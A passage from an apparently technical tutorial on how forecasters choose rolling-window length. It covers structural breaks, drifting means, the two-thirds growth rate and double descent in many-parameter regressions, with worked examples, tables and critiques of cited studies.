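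When the mean shifts more than once, forecast error can fall as the window lengthens, then rise, then fall again. Suppose a crisis raised the mean by one noise standard deviation for ten periods, and the mean returned to its old level five periods ago. A window of six gives an excess MSFE of 0.19. A window of 15 includes the whole crisis and raises the excess to 0.51. But a window of 100 gives only 0.02, because most of its data come from before the crisis, when the mean was the same as it is now. A forecaster who compared only windows of up to 15 would choose six and miss the much lower error of long windows.

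### A break in a regression

Forecasters usually estimate regressions rather than plain means. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, extend the argument to a regression whose coefficients change once. They find that the best window contains a larger share of pre-break data if the coefficients changed little, if few observations have arrived since the break, or if the noise variance rose at the break.

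When the noise variance stays the same and the predictors behave alike before and after the break, the best share of old data is

$$\frac{1}{2nR}, \qquad R = \frac{(x'\Delta)^2}{x'\Sigma^{-1}x} .$$

Here x holds today's predictors, Δ is the change in the coefficients divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and Σ is the average of $x_s x_s'$ over the window. The numerator of R is the square of the break's effect on today's forecast. The denominator reflects how strongly errors in the estimated coefficients affect that forecast, and it tends to grow with the number of predictors. In a model with only a constant, R is λ².

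The best window therefore depends on today's predictors as well as on the break. For example, suppose a regression has a constant and one predictor with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and its slope changed 20 observations ago by half the standard deviation of the noise. The best window is 25 observations if the predictor is 1 today, and 40 if it is 0.5. If the predictor is zero, the change in slope doesn't affect the forecast, so the whole sample is best. A forecaster with a fixed W would use too much old data in some months and too little in others, even if the process never changed again.

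A slope also needs more data than a mean. Pesaran and Timmermann calculate the average MSFE for a regression with one predictor and no constant, where the predictor and the noise are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. In units of the noise variance, their result implies

$$\text{excess MSFE} = \lambda^2\,\frac{(W-n)(W-n+2)}{W(W+2)} + \frac{1}{W-2} ,$$

where λ is now the change in the slope times the predictor's standard deviation, divided by that of the noise. The variance term is 1/(W − 2) instead of 1/W because a predictor may by chance hardly move during a short window, which leaves the slope poorly determined. With λ = 0.5 and n = 5, the best window is now 13 observations, compared with 8 for a mean. Its excess MSFE is 0.19. The five post-break observations alone give 0.33, which is worse than the 0.24 from the full sample of 100. Discarding everything from before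 the break would do more harm than ignoring the break altogether.

A change in the noise alters the value of old observations. If φ is the noise variance before the break divided by the variance after it, the best share of old data becomes

$$\frac{2-\varphi}{2(nR + 1 - \varphi)} ,$$

provided nR + 1 − φ is positive. Return to the break in the mean with n = 5 and λ = 0.5, measuring λ against the noise after the break. If the old data had half the noise variance of the new, the best window would lengthen only from 8.3 to 8.8 observations. If they had twice the variance, it would shrink to 5, and the forecaster should drop all of the old data. Quiet old data are worth only a little more than ordinary ones because their bias still limits how many the forecaster can use. If the coefficients did not change at all and only the noise increased, there is no bias to limit them, and an expanding window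 is best.

All these regression results assume strictly exogenous predictors, meaning that the predictors at every date are independent of the noise at every date. Pesaran and Timmermann concede that this assumption is unlikely to hold in practice, but they adopt it because it makes the results easy to understand. It guarantees that estimates from post-break data alone are unbiased, so any bias comes from including older data.

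### When a series predicts itself

Strict exogeneity fails whenever a model forecasts a series from its own past, because this month's noise becomes part of next month's predictor. Such models, called autoregressions, are among the most common in economics. The simplest is

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta y_{t-1} + \text{noise},$$

where β measures persistence, or how much of a deviation from the long-run mean carries over to the next period.

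Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, used 50,000 simulated samples per case to calculate how breaks affect these models. Even without a break, least squares underestimates β in short samples. When the true value was 0.9, the average estimate was 0.53 with 10 observations, 0.70 with 20 and 0.86 with 100. An estimate from a window that starts at the break is therefore biased too, and the shorter the window, the greater the bias.

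If persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.6, old data push the estimate of β up, while the small sample size pushes it down. The two errors partly cancel, so adding old data can reduce both bias and variance. Even with 100 observations since the break, the estimate was least biased when the sample also included three older ones.

If persistence rises from 0.6 to 0.9 instead, small-sample bias and the bias from pre-break data both push the estimate down. Adding older data can still help because a longer sample has less small-sample bias. With 10 to 20 observations since the break, adding up to 30 older ones reduced the overall bias. After a larger rise, from 0.3 to 0.9, the older data in most cases pulled the estimate down too far for this to work.

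Forecasts can be right on average even when the estimate of β is biased. Pesaran and Timmermann prove that this holds, even after a break in β or in the noise variance, if the long-run mean has not changed and the noise is symmetric. But the forecast at any given date is still likely to err in a predictable direction. An estimate of β that is too low pulls forecasts towards the mean, so they tend to be too low when the series is above its mean and too high when it is below.

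The researchers also shifted the long-run mean by one standard deviation of the noise while keeping β at 0.9. Forecasts were most accurate with the longer pre-break samples, and they concluded that an expanding window is hard to beat after breaks of this size. However, this break is mild, because the constant α equals the long-run mean times (1 − β) and so changed by only a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The model also multiplies the latest observation by about 0.9, so its forecasts follow the series towards the new level even if the estimated constant is out of date.

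### A mean that never stops moving

Many quantities seem to change a little all the time rather than once. A random walk is a simple model of this, in which the mean takes an independent step every period. The drift rate δ is the standard deviation of a step divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If δ is 0.1, the mean typically moves by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation in one period and by one standard deviation in 100 periods.

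Noise in the observations again adds 1/W to the excess MSFE of a rolling mean. The rest comes from the steps that the mean has taken since each observation. An observation at lag j reflects none of the last j steps. All W observations miss the latest step, W − 1 of them miss the step before it, and only the oldest misses the step that followed it. The forecast therefore misses the whole of the latest step, a fraction (W − 1)/W of the one before, and so on down to 1/W. Because the steps are independent, their variances add up:

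$$\text{excess MSFE} = \frac{1}{W} + \delta^2\,\frac{1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + W^2}{W^2} = \frac{1}{W} + \delta^2\,\frac{(W+1)(2W+1)}{6W} .$$

The second term does the job that squared bias did after a single break. It grows by about δ²/3 with each observation the forecaster adds to the window. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W^* = \sqrt{\frac{3}{\delta^2} + \frac{1}{2}} \approx \frac{\sqrt 3}{\delta} .$$

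Doubling the drift rate halves the best window length. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise while the steps stay the same size halves δ, which doubles the best window length.

For δ = 0.1, the best window is about 17 observations, with an excess MSFE of 0.12. Windows of 5 and 60 both give about 0.22, almost all of it from noise at 5 and from drift at 60. The excess MSFE changes little near the best window, staying below 0.14 for any length from 10 to 30. It depends on the ratio of the window to the best length, so a window three times too long does about as badly as one three times too short.

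Exponential smoothing suits this process better, because each observation becomes a little less relevant with every step the mean takes. Pesaran and colleagues show that, given a long history, the best weights are those of exponential smoothing with

$$\delta = \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt\gamma} .$$

The excess MSFE is then 1/γ − 1. For δ = 0.1, γ is about 0.905 and the excess is about 0.105, compared with 0.12 for the best rolling mean. When the noise in the outcome is included, the rolling mean's MSFE is only 1.4% higher. *Some properties of a simple moving average when applied to forecasting* (Johnston, Boylan and colleagues, 1999) similarly found that the penalty for using a simple average on a drifting level is typically below 3%. A badly chosen window length increases forecast error far more than the rolling window's abrupt cut-off does.

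The formula for the rolling mean uses only the variance of the steps and the fact that they average zero and are uncorrelated, so it also applies when the mean moves unevenly. Suppose the mean usually stays put, but in each period has a 1 in 25 chance of jumping by 0.5σ, up or down with equal odds. Then δ is 0.5 × √(1/25) = 0.1, and the best fixed window is again 17, a compromise for a forecaster who cannot see when the jumps occur. Five observations after an isolated jump of this size, the best window would be about 8, and long after the jump it would be much longer than 17.

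The theoretical case for keeping W fixed is clearest when the process keeps changing at the same rate, because the best window length then stays the same however much history accumulates. If the process breaks only once, the best window grows with every new observation, and a fixed W eventually discards useful data from after the break.

### Smooth change and the two-thirds rate

Some coefficients change more regularly than a random walk. For example, a coefficient may rise for years as an industry adopts a new technology, then level off. Inoue and colleagues assume that each coefficient follows a smooth curve over the sample and is still changing at the forecast date. They prove that the best window length then grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, where T is the sample size. Their proof covers forecasts several periods ahead and predictors that include past outcomes, which Pesaran and Timmermann's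 regression results exclude.

The case of a moving mean shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose that at the forecast date the mean is changing at a pace that would carry it c noise standard deviations over the length of the whole sample. It moves by c/T per observation. The data in the window are about W/2 periods old on average, so the forecast misses by about cW/(2T), and

$$\text{excess MSFE} \approx \frac{c^2W^2}{4T^2} + \frac{1}{W} .$$

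The minimum is at

$$W^* = \left(\frac{2}{c^2}\right)^{1/3} T^{2/3} .$$

With eight times as many observations, the best window is four times as long, so it covers half as large a fraction of the sample.

The conventional bandwidth rule, which makes the bandwidth shrink as $T^{-1/5}$ relative to the sample, would make the window grow faster, in proportion to $T^{4/5}$. That rule suits an average centred on the date of interest. If the curve is rising, earlier observations are too low and later ones too high, and the errors largely cancel. A forecaster has only earlier observations, so the bias is larger and the best window is shorter.

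The theorem also assumes that T grows by packing more observations into a curve that stays fixed from the start of the sample to the end, so the change per observation shrinks. If T grows instead because we collect another 30 years of data on a process that keeps changing at the same annual pace, c grows along with T and the best window length stays the same.

Switching from quarterly to monthly data over the same 30 years comes closer to the theorem's set-up. The sample triples from 120 to 360 observations, so the number of observations in the best window grows by a factor of $3^{2/3}$, or about 2.1. If the best window was 40 quarters (ten years) before, it would now be about 83 months (seven years), assuming that each monthly figure is as noisy as a quarterly one. Economists often use ten years at both frequencies, which is inconsistent with this calculation.

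Inoue and colleagues say the $T^{2/3}$ rate "is not useful in practice" because the constant that multiplies it is unknown. In the example, this constant depends on c, the current speed of change relative to the noise, which the forecaster is unsure about. With 1,000 observations, $T^{2/3}$ is 100, but the best window is about 317 if c is 0.25, 126 if c is 1 and 50 if c is 4. Inoue and colleagues therefore propose a way of choosing the window from the data.

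The theorem requires a smooth curve, so it excludes sudden breaks. When the change is rougher, the best window is shorter. For a random walk whose total movement over the sample stays the same as T grows, δ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. The best window, √3/δ, therefore grows only as $T^{1/2}$, which agrees with Nishi's result.

### The two-thirds rate in 93 series

Halkiewicz (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, compared the two-thirds rate with data. The study concerns prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the outcome with a given probability, here 90%. Halkiewicz fits the forecasting model to all the data so far but sets the interval's width using only the latest m forecast errors. The window m differs from the estimation window W but involves a similar compromise, because the width is unreliable when m is small and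 may be out of date when m is large. If the distribution of errors drifts smoothly enough, the best m also grows as $T^{2/3}$.

The 93 series come from the M4 competition, a large public contest between forecasting methods. They range from yearly to daily data and from about 20 to 9,000 observations. Halkiewicz found the best m for each series using a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalises outcomes outside them, then estimated the exponent by regressing the log of the best m on log T.

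| Series in the regression | Estimated exponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 93 | 0.776 | 0.710 to 0.841 |
| All 93, with controls for frequency | 0.614 | 0.424 to 0.805 |
| Daily | 0.670 | 0.422 to 0.917 |
| Weekly | 0.237 | −0.148 to 0.623 |
| Monthly | 0.893 | 0.432 to 1.354 |
| Quarterly | 1.483 | 0.871 to 2.095 |
| Yearly | 0.922 | −0.123 to 1.966 |

The simple regression rejects a rate of two thirds. The version with controls for frequency, which Halkiewicz prefers, is consistent with two thirds, but its interval also includes one half (the rate for a random walk) and four fifths (the conventional bandwidth rate). The estimates for individual frequencies vary widely, and the intervals for weekly and quarterly series exclude two thirds.

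Halkiewicz argues that the simple regression is biased upwards because the constant in front of $T^{2/3}$ varies with frequency, and daily series are long but have small constants. Small constants in long series would bias the estimate downwards. In the results, however, daily series had larger constants than yearly ones, with the best m typically 3.3 times $T^{2/3}$ for daily series and 1.7 times for yearly ones. That would bias the estimate upwards, so the controls may still be justified, but for a different reason.

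The search range also favoured the predicted exponent of two thirds. Halkiewicz tried 30 values of m for each series, from 0.1 to 4 times $T^{2/3}$. Because this range grows as $T^{2/3}$, even picking values from it at random would produce an exponent near two thirds. The best m was at the edge of the range for only seven series, so the limits rarely constrained the choice, but part of the strong relationship between m and T comes from the design. The results support using longer windows for longer series more firmly than they support the exponent.

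They also show how much the unknown constant matters. Halkiewicz applied the method to six other series, including daily returns on the S&P 500 share index and European electricity demand. The share index series had 6,216 observations and did best with an m of 17, the shortest tried. The electricity series was similar in length, at 7,333 observations, but did best with an m of 1,748, about 100 times as long.

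## Why short windows fail when a model has many parameters

The best windows in the previous section were often short, about 8 observations after a recent break and 17 for a slowly drifting mean. Those lengths suit a model with one parameter, but a regression with ten predictors needs much more data. With only 12 observations, it will usually forecast worse than a model that ignores the predictors, even if the process has never changed.

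### Estimation noise and the number of parameters

Take a regression with p predictors, no constant and coefficients that never change. The predictors are normal with mean zero, and independent of each other and from one date to the next. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the exact error of its forecasts. If the window holds at least p + 2 observations,

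$$\text{excess MSFE} = \frac{p}{W-p-1} .$$

The variance term of 1/(W − 2) in the previous section is the case of one predictor.

| Window length W | p = 1 | p = 10 | p = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.10 | 10 | – |
| 20 | 0.06 | 1.1 | – |
| 60 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 5.6 |
| 120 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.72 |

When the window is long, the excess is close to p/W, so halving the window roughly doubles the excess. But with ten predictors, cutting the window from 20 observations to 12 multiplies the excess by nine.

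The formula follows from how least squares estimates a single coefficient. Least squares can use only the part of that predictor's movement that the other p − 1 predictors cannot reproduce, which leaves W − p + 1 independent movements. The coefficient's variance is the noise variance divided by the sum of the squares of these movements. On average, this equals the noise variance divided by W − p − 1, so the variances of the p coefficients add up to an average of p/(W − p − 1) times the noise variance.

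With ten predictors and 12 observations, each coefficient depends on three such movements. Its variance is below 0.42 in half of all windows but averages 1, because it is very large in the few windows where all three movements are close to zero. With 11 observations, only two movements remain and the average variance is infinite. Each forecast is still finite, but a few have errors so large that the average squared error does not converge as more windows are included.

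### How one observation can change the forecast

Suppose the shop owner uses extra advertisements and leaflets to explain sales above their usual level. Each extra advertisement really adds 2 sales on average, and so does each extra hundred leaflets. In the first week she runs one extra advertisement, hands out 100 extra leaflets, and sells 4 extra units. In the second week she runs one extra advertisement and hands out 110 extra leaflets. The average for such a week would be 4.2 extra units, but she sells 5.

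With W = 2, only one pair of coefficients fits. The ten additional leaflets seem to have produced one more sale, so in this fit a hundred leaflets add 10 sales and an advertisement subtracts 6. For a week with one extra advertisement and 200 extra leaflets, the forecast is 14 extra sales, while the true average is 6.

In the third week she has two extra advertisements and 100 extra leaflets, and sells 6 extra units, exactly as expected. Least squares on all three weeks gives estimates of 1.6 sales per advertisement and 2.8 per hundred leaflets, and the forecast drops from 14 to 7.2.

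The first two weeks gave a poor estimate because advertisements and leaflets moved almost together. Counting leaflets in hundreds, the difference between them was 0 in one week and 0.1 in the other. Least squares has to divide by that 0.1 to separate the two effects, which turns 0.8 units of noise into an error of 8 in the leaflet coefficient. In the third week, the difference was 1 in the other direction, which provided the variation needed to separate the effects more accurately.

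Such data are near-singular, meaning that the matrix X′X is close to having no inverse. The singular values of X measure how much the data vary along different combinations of the predictors, and a value near zero means that a combination hardly varied. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, uses the smallest singular value to explain where forecast error peaks. When there are many predictors and W is close to p, chance alone will leave some combination with almost no variation, even if no two predictors move together.

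### When more data makes forecasts worse

If the window has fewer observations than the model has parameters, the forecaster can use the ridgeless, or minimum-norm, estimate found in complex return models. Of all the coefficients that fit the window perfectly, it picks those with the smallest sum of squares. *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2026) points out that this choice makes no difference to the fit. It affects the forecast only when the predictors at the forecast date are not a linear combination of those in the window.

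Write S for the signal strength, meaning the variance in the outcome that the predictors cause, divided by the noise variance. For windows of at most p − 2 observations, the result of Belkin and colleagues becomes

$$\text{excess MSFE} = S\Big(1-\frac{W}{p}\Big) + \frac{W}{p-W-1} .$$

The part with S is signal that the model has not learned, because W observations cover only W of the p directions in which the predictors can move. The rest is noise that the model has fitted. When W is far below p, there are many perfect fits, and some have small coefficients. As W approaches p, the set of perfect fits shrinks until only one remains, and reproducing the noise makes its coefficients huge.

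Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, studied a case with 1,000 predictors and S = 100, and found that simulations closely matched the theory. The two formulas give these values:

| Window length W | Signal not learned | Noise fitted | Excess MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 500 | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| 900 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 990 | 1 | 110 | 111 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 111 | 111 |
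| 1,100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A forecaster with 990 observations does worse than one with none. As the window grows, the error falls, rises to a peak where the window length W is close to the number of parameters p, and then falls again. This pattern is called sample-wise double descent. It also appears when the sample stays the same and the model grows, because the error depends on the sample size relative to the model's complexity, as *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) stresses. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives the distribution of the error as well as its average, so a researcher can compare confidence intervals for two sample sizes.

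Error falls at first only if the signal is strong. According to the formula, it falls until W is about p(1 − 1/√S), which is 900 in Nakkiran's example. If S is below 1, each extra observation makes the forecast worse until the window passes the peak.

Even then it takes a while to recover. Let R² be the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors could explain if the forecaster knew their coefficients. Unregularised least squares beats a forecast of zero only if

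$$W > \frac{p}{R^2} + 1 .$$

A model with ten predictors needs more than 21 observations if the predictors could explain half of the variance. If they could explain only 1%, which would be respectable for monthly stock returns, it needs more than 1,001 monthly observations, or over 83 years of data.

These calculations assume that observations at different dates are independent, which is rarely true of time series. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) shows that the peak gets flatter if the predictors and the noise are correlated over time in the same way, but sharper if only the predictors are. Return forecasting is closer to the second, more harmful case, since predictors such as the dividend-price ratio move slowly while the noise in returns has little correlation from one month to the next.

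Evidence from real data is more mixed. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured how the error of many classification methods changed with sample size on 72 datasets. It detected a peak in 4.4% of cases, below the 5% that the test could produce by chance. But the peaks were concentrated in a few methods. For linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of least squares, they occurred where the sample size roughly equaled the number of inputs, as the theory predicts. Ensembles of decision trees mostly behaved well.

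### What regularisation does to the peak

With a ridge penalty of λ = 1, the shop owner's estimates from the first two weeks are 1.7 sales per advertisement and 1.8 per hundred leaflets, and the forecast is 5.4. Adding the third week raises the forecast only to 5.5.

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that with the best penalty, an extra observation never raises the expected error. Their proof covers independent normal predictors with equal variances. The best penalty is p/S whatever the window length, and the error is

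$$\text{excess MSFE} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{1}{\gamma_i^2+\lambda} ,$$

where the γᵢ are the singular values of the data, with zeros for directions the window does not cover. Without λ, a singular value near zero would make its term explode. With λ, no term can exceed 1/λ, so the sum cannot exceed p/λ = S, the error of always forecasting zero. Penalties above the best one also remove the peak.

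However, the forecaster has to estimate S, and a penalty that is too small removes only part of the peak. Yan and colleagues still found peaks when they used a ridge classifier with the software's default penalty. Rescaling every input to the same range almost eliminated them, but standardising the inputs did not. Nakkiran and colleagues also construct a case, with non-normal predictors and noise of unequal variance, in which more data makes predictions worse even with the best ridge penalty.

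A model can be regularised without an explicit penalty. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) shows that including many irrelevant predictors can shrink the coefficients on the useful ones much as a penalty would. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) lists stopping training early as another way to do this, and suggests that such practices may explain why studies of large neural networks generally do not find double descent.

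Even without the peak, a short window lacks the information needed to estimate many parameters. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) forecasts returns with 600 predictors and 12 months of data. If those predictors were independent, fitting noise would add only 0.02 to a ridgeless model's excess MSFE, but the model would miss 98% of the signal. In practice, the predictors in such models are far from independent, which makes their forecasts resemble averages of recent returns.

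### Why richer models want longer windows

Once the process changes, the forecaster has to weigh this noise against the bias from old data. In the smooth-change example of the previous section, replacing the variance 1/W with p/W gives

$$W^* = \left(\frac{2p}{c^2}\right)^{1/3} T^{2/3} ,$$

so a model with eight times as many parameters needs a window twice as long. This assumes that the extra parameters bring no extra change. If every coefficient follows its own random walk at the same drift rate δ, the error from drift grows with p as fast as the noise does, and the best window stays near √3/δ provided that is well above p.

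Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, derive a more general bound that also covers machine-learning models. The excess error is at most the sum of three terms. Misspecification is the error from using too simple a model, so a richer model reduces it. Statistical uncertainty comes from limited data and is larger for richer models. Nonstationarity is the largest distance between today's distribution and that of any period in the window. A longer window reduces the statistical uncertainty but can increase, and never reduces, the nonstationarity.

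In their worked example, the outcome depends on one predictor through a straight line plus a wave of height γ. The slope of the line changes by η each period. A linear model misses the wave but needs only about $\eta^{-1/2}$ observations, while a flexible model captures the wave and needs about $\eta^{-3/5}$. With γ = 0.1 and every unspecified constant set to 1, the bounds are:

| Change in slope per period, η | Linear model: window | Linear model: error bound | Flexible model: window | Flexible model: error bound |
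|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.012 | 4,000 | 0.008 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.030 | 250 | 0.050 |

The flexible model wins when change is slow, and the linear one when it is fast.

Capponi and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these three error terms in the worst case. Ordinary drift is milder than the worst case because squared bias grows with the square of the window length, not in proportion to it. Under ordinary drift, the best window in the example would be longer for each model, and the flexible model would still need a longer window than the other.

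### A test on industry returns

A test of this idea used daily returns of 17 US industry portfolios from September 1987 to November 2016. It had 129 predictors: 94 portfolios built from company characteristics, 15 macroeconomic and risk factors, three standard market factors, and the previous day's return for each of the 17 industries.

They began with three models, refitted every month. One was a ridge regression fitted to the latest 64 months. The other two were random forests, which average many decision trees, with one fitted to the latest 64 months and the other to all available history. During the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2007–2009, the ridge regression beat the full-history forest in more than half of the industries, but those two models differ in both type and window. The two forests differ only in window, and the 64-month forest did better in at least half of the industries in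 several years, including 1994, 1996 and 2003.

The main experiment used the data to choose among random forests and three kinds of penalised linear regression, each with several settings and with training windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 months or the full history. A four-month window holds about 84 trading days, fewer than the number of predictors, so unpenalised least squares would have had no unique solution.

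The researchers chose each month's winner by tournament. They set aside a fifth of each month's trading days for validation, then drew one candidate at random and compared it with each of the others. Those that beat it went on to the next round, and the process repeated until the candidate drawn beat all that remained.

Each comparison averaged the difference between the two models' squared errors over recent validation days. The procedure included more days to reduce noise, unless the longer average differed from shorter ones by more than noise could explain, so the number of days varied between pairs. Comparing models on the same days also cancels fluctuations that affect both.

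The comparison methods selected from the same candidates but used a fixed length of validation history. Another comparison, a regime-switching model, assumed that the market alternates between two states, each with its own linear regression. The table shows R² against a forecast of zero, averaged over the industries.

| Method | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
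| Tournament | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Latest 32 months of validation data | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Latest 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All validation data | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Cross-validation on 36 months | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Regime-switching model | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

The tournament's R² over the whole period was 14% higher than the best rival's, but this corresponds to an MSFE only about 0.6% lower. The monthly Sharpe ratio rose from 0.30 to 0.33 for portfolios that balanced expected return against risk, and from 0.35 to 0.36 for portfolios that used only the sign of each forecast.

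The fixed-length rivals could also pick any model and training window, so the table measures only the benefit of adapting the validation history. The simpler comparison of three models provides the evidence on how much a forecaster gains by choosing the model and training window together instead of fixing one of them.

The level of R² is also surprisingly high for daily returns. The researchers write that they lag their factors to avoid using future information, but also that they assign each monthly value, including the returns on ten portfolios, to every trading day of the same month. Unless they lagged those returns by a month, forecasts made early in a month used returns from later that month. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the level of R², since all the methods used the same predictors.

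### No right window without a model

The right window length depends on the model as well as the data series. With p predictors, unpenalised least squares needs 11p + 1 observations to keep the excess MSFE from estimation at 0.1. That is 12 observations for one predictor, 111 for ten and 1,420 for the 129 in the industry study.

Window length also determines which model is best. When a forecaster leaves out a useful predictor, its effect becomes part of the noise. The formula of Belkin and colleagues implies that adding a predictor to the p already in the model improves forecasts only if the variance of its effect is more than 1/(W − p − 2) times the variance of the remaining noise. For a tenth predictor, this threshold is 1% with 120 observations, 2% with 60, 11% with 20 and 100% with 12. If the variance of its effect is 5% of the noise variance, the tenth predictor should therefore be included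 when W is 60 but left out when W is 20.

*The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) found a similar dependence on window length in models that explain stock returns with a large set of candidate factors. It compared a ridgeless model, which uses every factor, with a sparse one, which can use no more factors than there are months in the window. With windows of 12, 60 and 180 months, the sparse model eventually did better as the number of candidates grew. The number at which it overtook the ridgeless model differed between windows, and at 12 months the ranking kept fluctuating.

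## Why forecasts and their accuracy jump

A rolling-window forecast changes even when the new data are unremarkable, because each update removes an old observation as well as adding a new one. Its accuracy can also rise and fall sharply when the model and window length stay the same. One cause is that the error becomes very large when W is close to the number of parameters, but the causes below affect even a simple rolling mean.

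### The observation that leaves

When the window moves forward by one period, W − 1 of its observations stay. The forecast therefore changes by

$$\hat y_{\text{new}} - \hat y_{\text{old}} = \frac{y_{\text{newest}} - y_{\text{departing}}}{W} .$$

The shop owner's forecast rose from 16 to 17 because week 7's sales of 17 replaced week 4's sales of 14, and (17 − 14)/3 = 1. If week 7's sales had been 16, exactly as she forecast, her next forecast would still have risen, to 16.67, because the 14 would have left the window. With an expanding mean or exponential smoothing, an outcome that equals the forecast leaves the next forecast unchanged.

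If the outcomes are independent with variance σ², the observation entering the window and the one leaving it each contribute σ²/W² to the variance of the revision, so half of that variance comes from dropping old data. The owner could calculate the effect of the departing observation in advance, since she knows at the end of week 6 that the 14 will drop out next.

Exponential smoothing with the same average age produces larger revisions. Their variance is 4σ²/(W(W + 1)), about twice that of the rolling mean's revisions, but almost all of it comes from the newest outcome (95% when W is 20). For the rolling mean, a larger share of the variance is unrelated to the newest outcome.

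When an observation leaves the window, the resulting change in the forecast is pure noise only if the process is stable. After a break, each observation from before it that leaves the window moves the forecast towards the new mean, which is why forecasters use a rolling window.

### One extreme observation

Suppose one observation is 10 noise standard deviations above an unchanged mean. With W = 20, this outlier raises the rolling forecast by 0.5 standard deviations for 20 periods. When it leaves the window, the effect disappears at once. The table compares the rolling forecast with exponential smoothing of the same average age (γ = 19/21) and with a straight line fitted to the same 20 observations.

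| Lag of the outlier | Rolling mean | Exponential smoothing | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.23 | −0.21 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.14 | −1.00 |
| 21 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

Exponential smoothing reacts more to the outlier at first, but the resulting error fades gradually. The fitted line gives its oldest observations negative weights, so the high outlier pulls the forecast down once it is among them. When the outlier leaves the window, the forecast jumps up by one standard deviation.

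The squared shifts that the outlier causes in the forecasts sum to 5 times the noise variance for both the rolling mean and exponential smoothing, because their squared weights have the same sum. For the fitted line, they sum to about 22 times the noise variance. In a rolling mean over W observations, an outlier of size k shifts W forecasts by k/W each, so the squared shifts sum to k²/W. A longer window therefore holds the outlier for longer but dilutes it enough to reduce the total.

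The outlier distorts a comparison between windows more on the day it occurs. Every method misses it by about 10 standard deviations, but the higher forecast misses by slightly less, and squaring magnifies the difference. If two forecasts differ by d, their squared errors differ by about 20d. In a stable process, forecasts from windows of 10 and 60 typically differ by 0.29 standard deviations, so their squared errors on that day differ by about 5.8. The longer window's lower variance reduces its expected squared error by only 0.083 per forecast. If the shorter window's forecast happens to be higher that day, its gain can therefore outweigh the longer window's advantage over about 70 ordinary days.

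An outlier can also make neighbouring window lengths disagree. Lengthening a window from W to W + 1 changes the forecast by

$$\frac{y_{(W+1)} - \hat y_W}{W+1} ,$$

where $y_{(W+1)}$ is the outcome at lag W + 1. With ordinary independent data and W = 20, this change has a standard deviation of 0.05σ, which hardly matters. If the outlier is at lag 21, the change is about 0.48σ.

### The error path after a break

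Suppose the mean shifts permanently by one noise standard deviation, so λ = 1. The excess MSFE at each later date is then the squared bias plus 1/W, from the formula for a break in the mean.

| Observations since the break, n | W = 10 | W = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 45 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

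With W = 60, the excess error is about 60 times as large just after the break as 60 periods later. The shorter window does better for the first 42 observations after the break, and the longer one does better from then on.

Adding up the squared bias over all the forecasts that a break affects gives

$$\lambda^2\,\frac{(W+1)(2W+1)}{6W} ,$$

which is 3.85 for the window of 10 and 20.5 for the window of 60. The longer window therefore loses an extra 16.7 at each break and gains back 0.083 per forecast from its lower variance. It needs about 200 forecasts to recover from one break.

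Few tests in economics are that long, so their results depend heavily on the number and timing of breaks. The next table shows the average excess MSFE in a test of 120 forecasts, or ten years of monthly data.

| Breaks (λ = 1) | W = 10 | W = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.017 |
| One, 30 periods before the test begins | 0.100 | 0.039 |
| One, halfway through the test | 0.132 | 0.188 |
| One, affecting only the last five forecasts | 0.128 | 0.056 |
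| Two, at the start and halfway through | 0.164 | 0.358 |

The shorter window forecasts more accurately when the test contains a break and most of the adjustment after it. If the break comes just before the end, the test includes the first few errors, when both windows do badly, but stops before the shorter window has gained much from adjusting faster. A forecaster who concluded from the third row that short windows suit this series would be generalising from one event.

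### Why accuracy does not change steadily with window length

After a single break, or with steady drift, error first falls and then rises as the window gets longer. A cycle produces a more complicated pattern. For example, a noiseless monthly sine wave with an amplitude of 1 and a period of 12 months has a variance of 0.5, which is also the MSFE of always forecasting the average.

The average of the last W values of a sine wave is another sine wave, (W + 1)/2 months behind the outcome. Its height is

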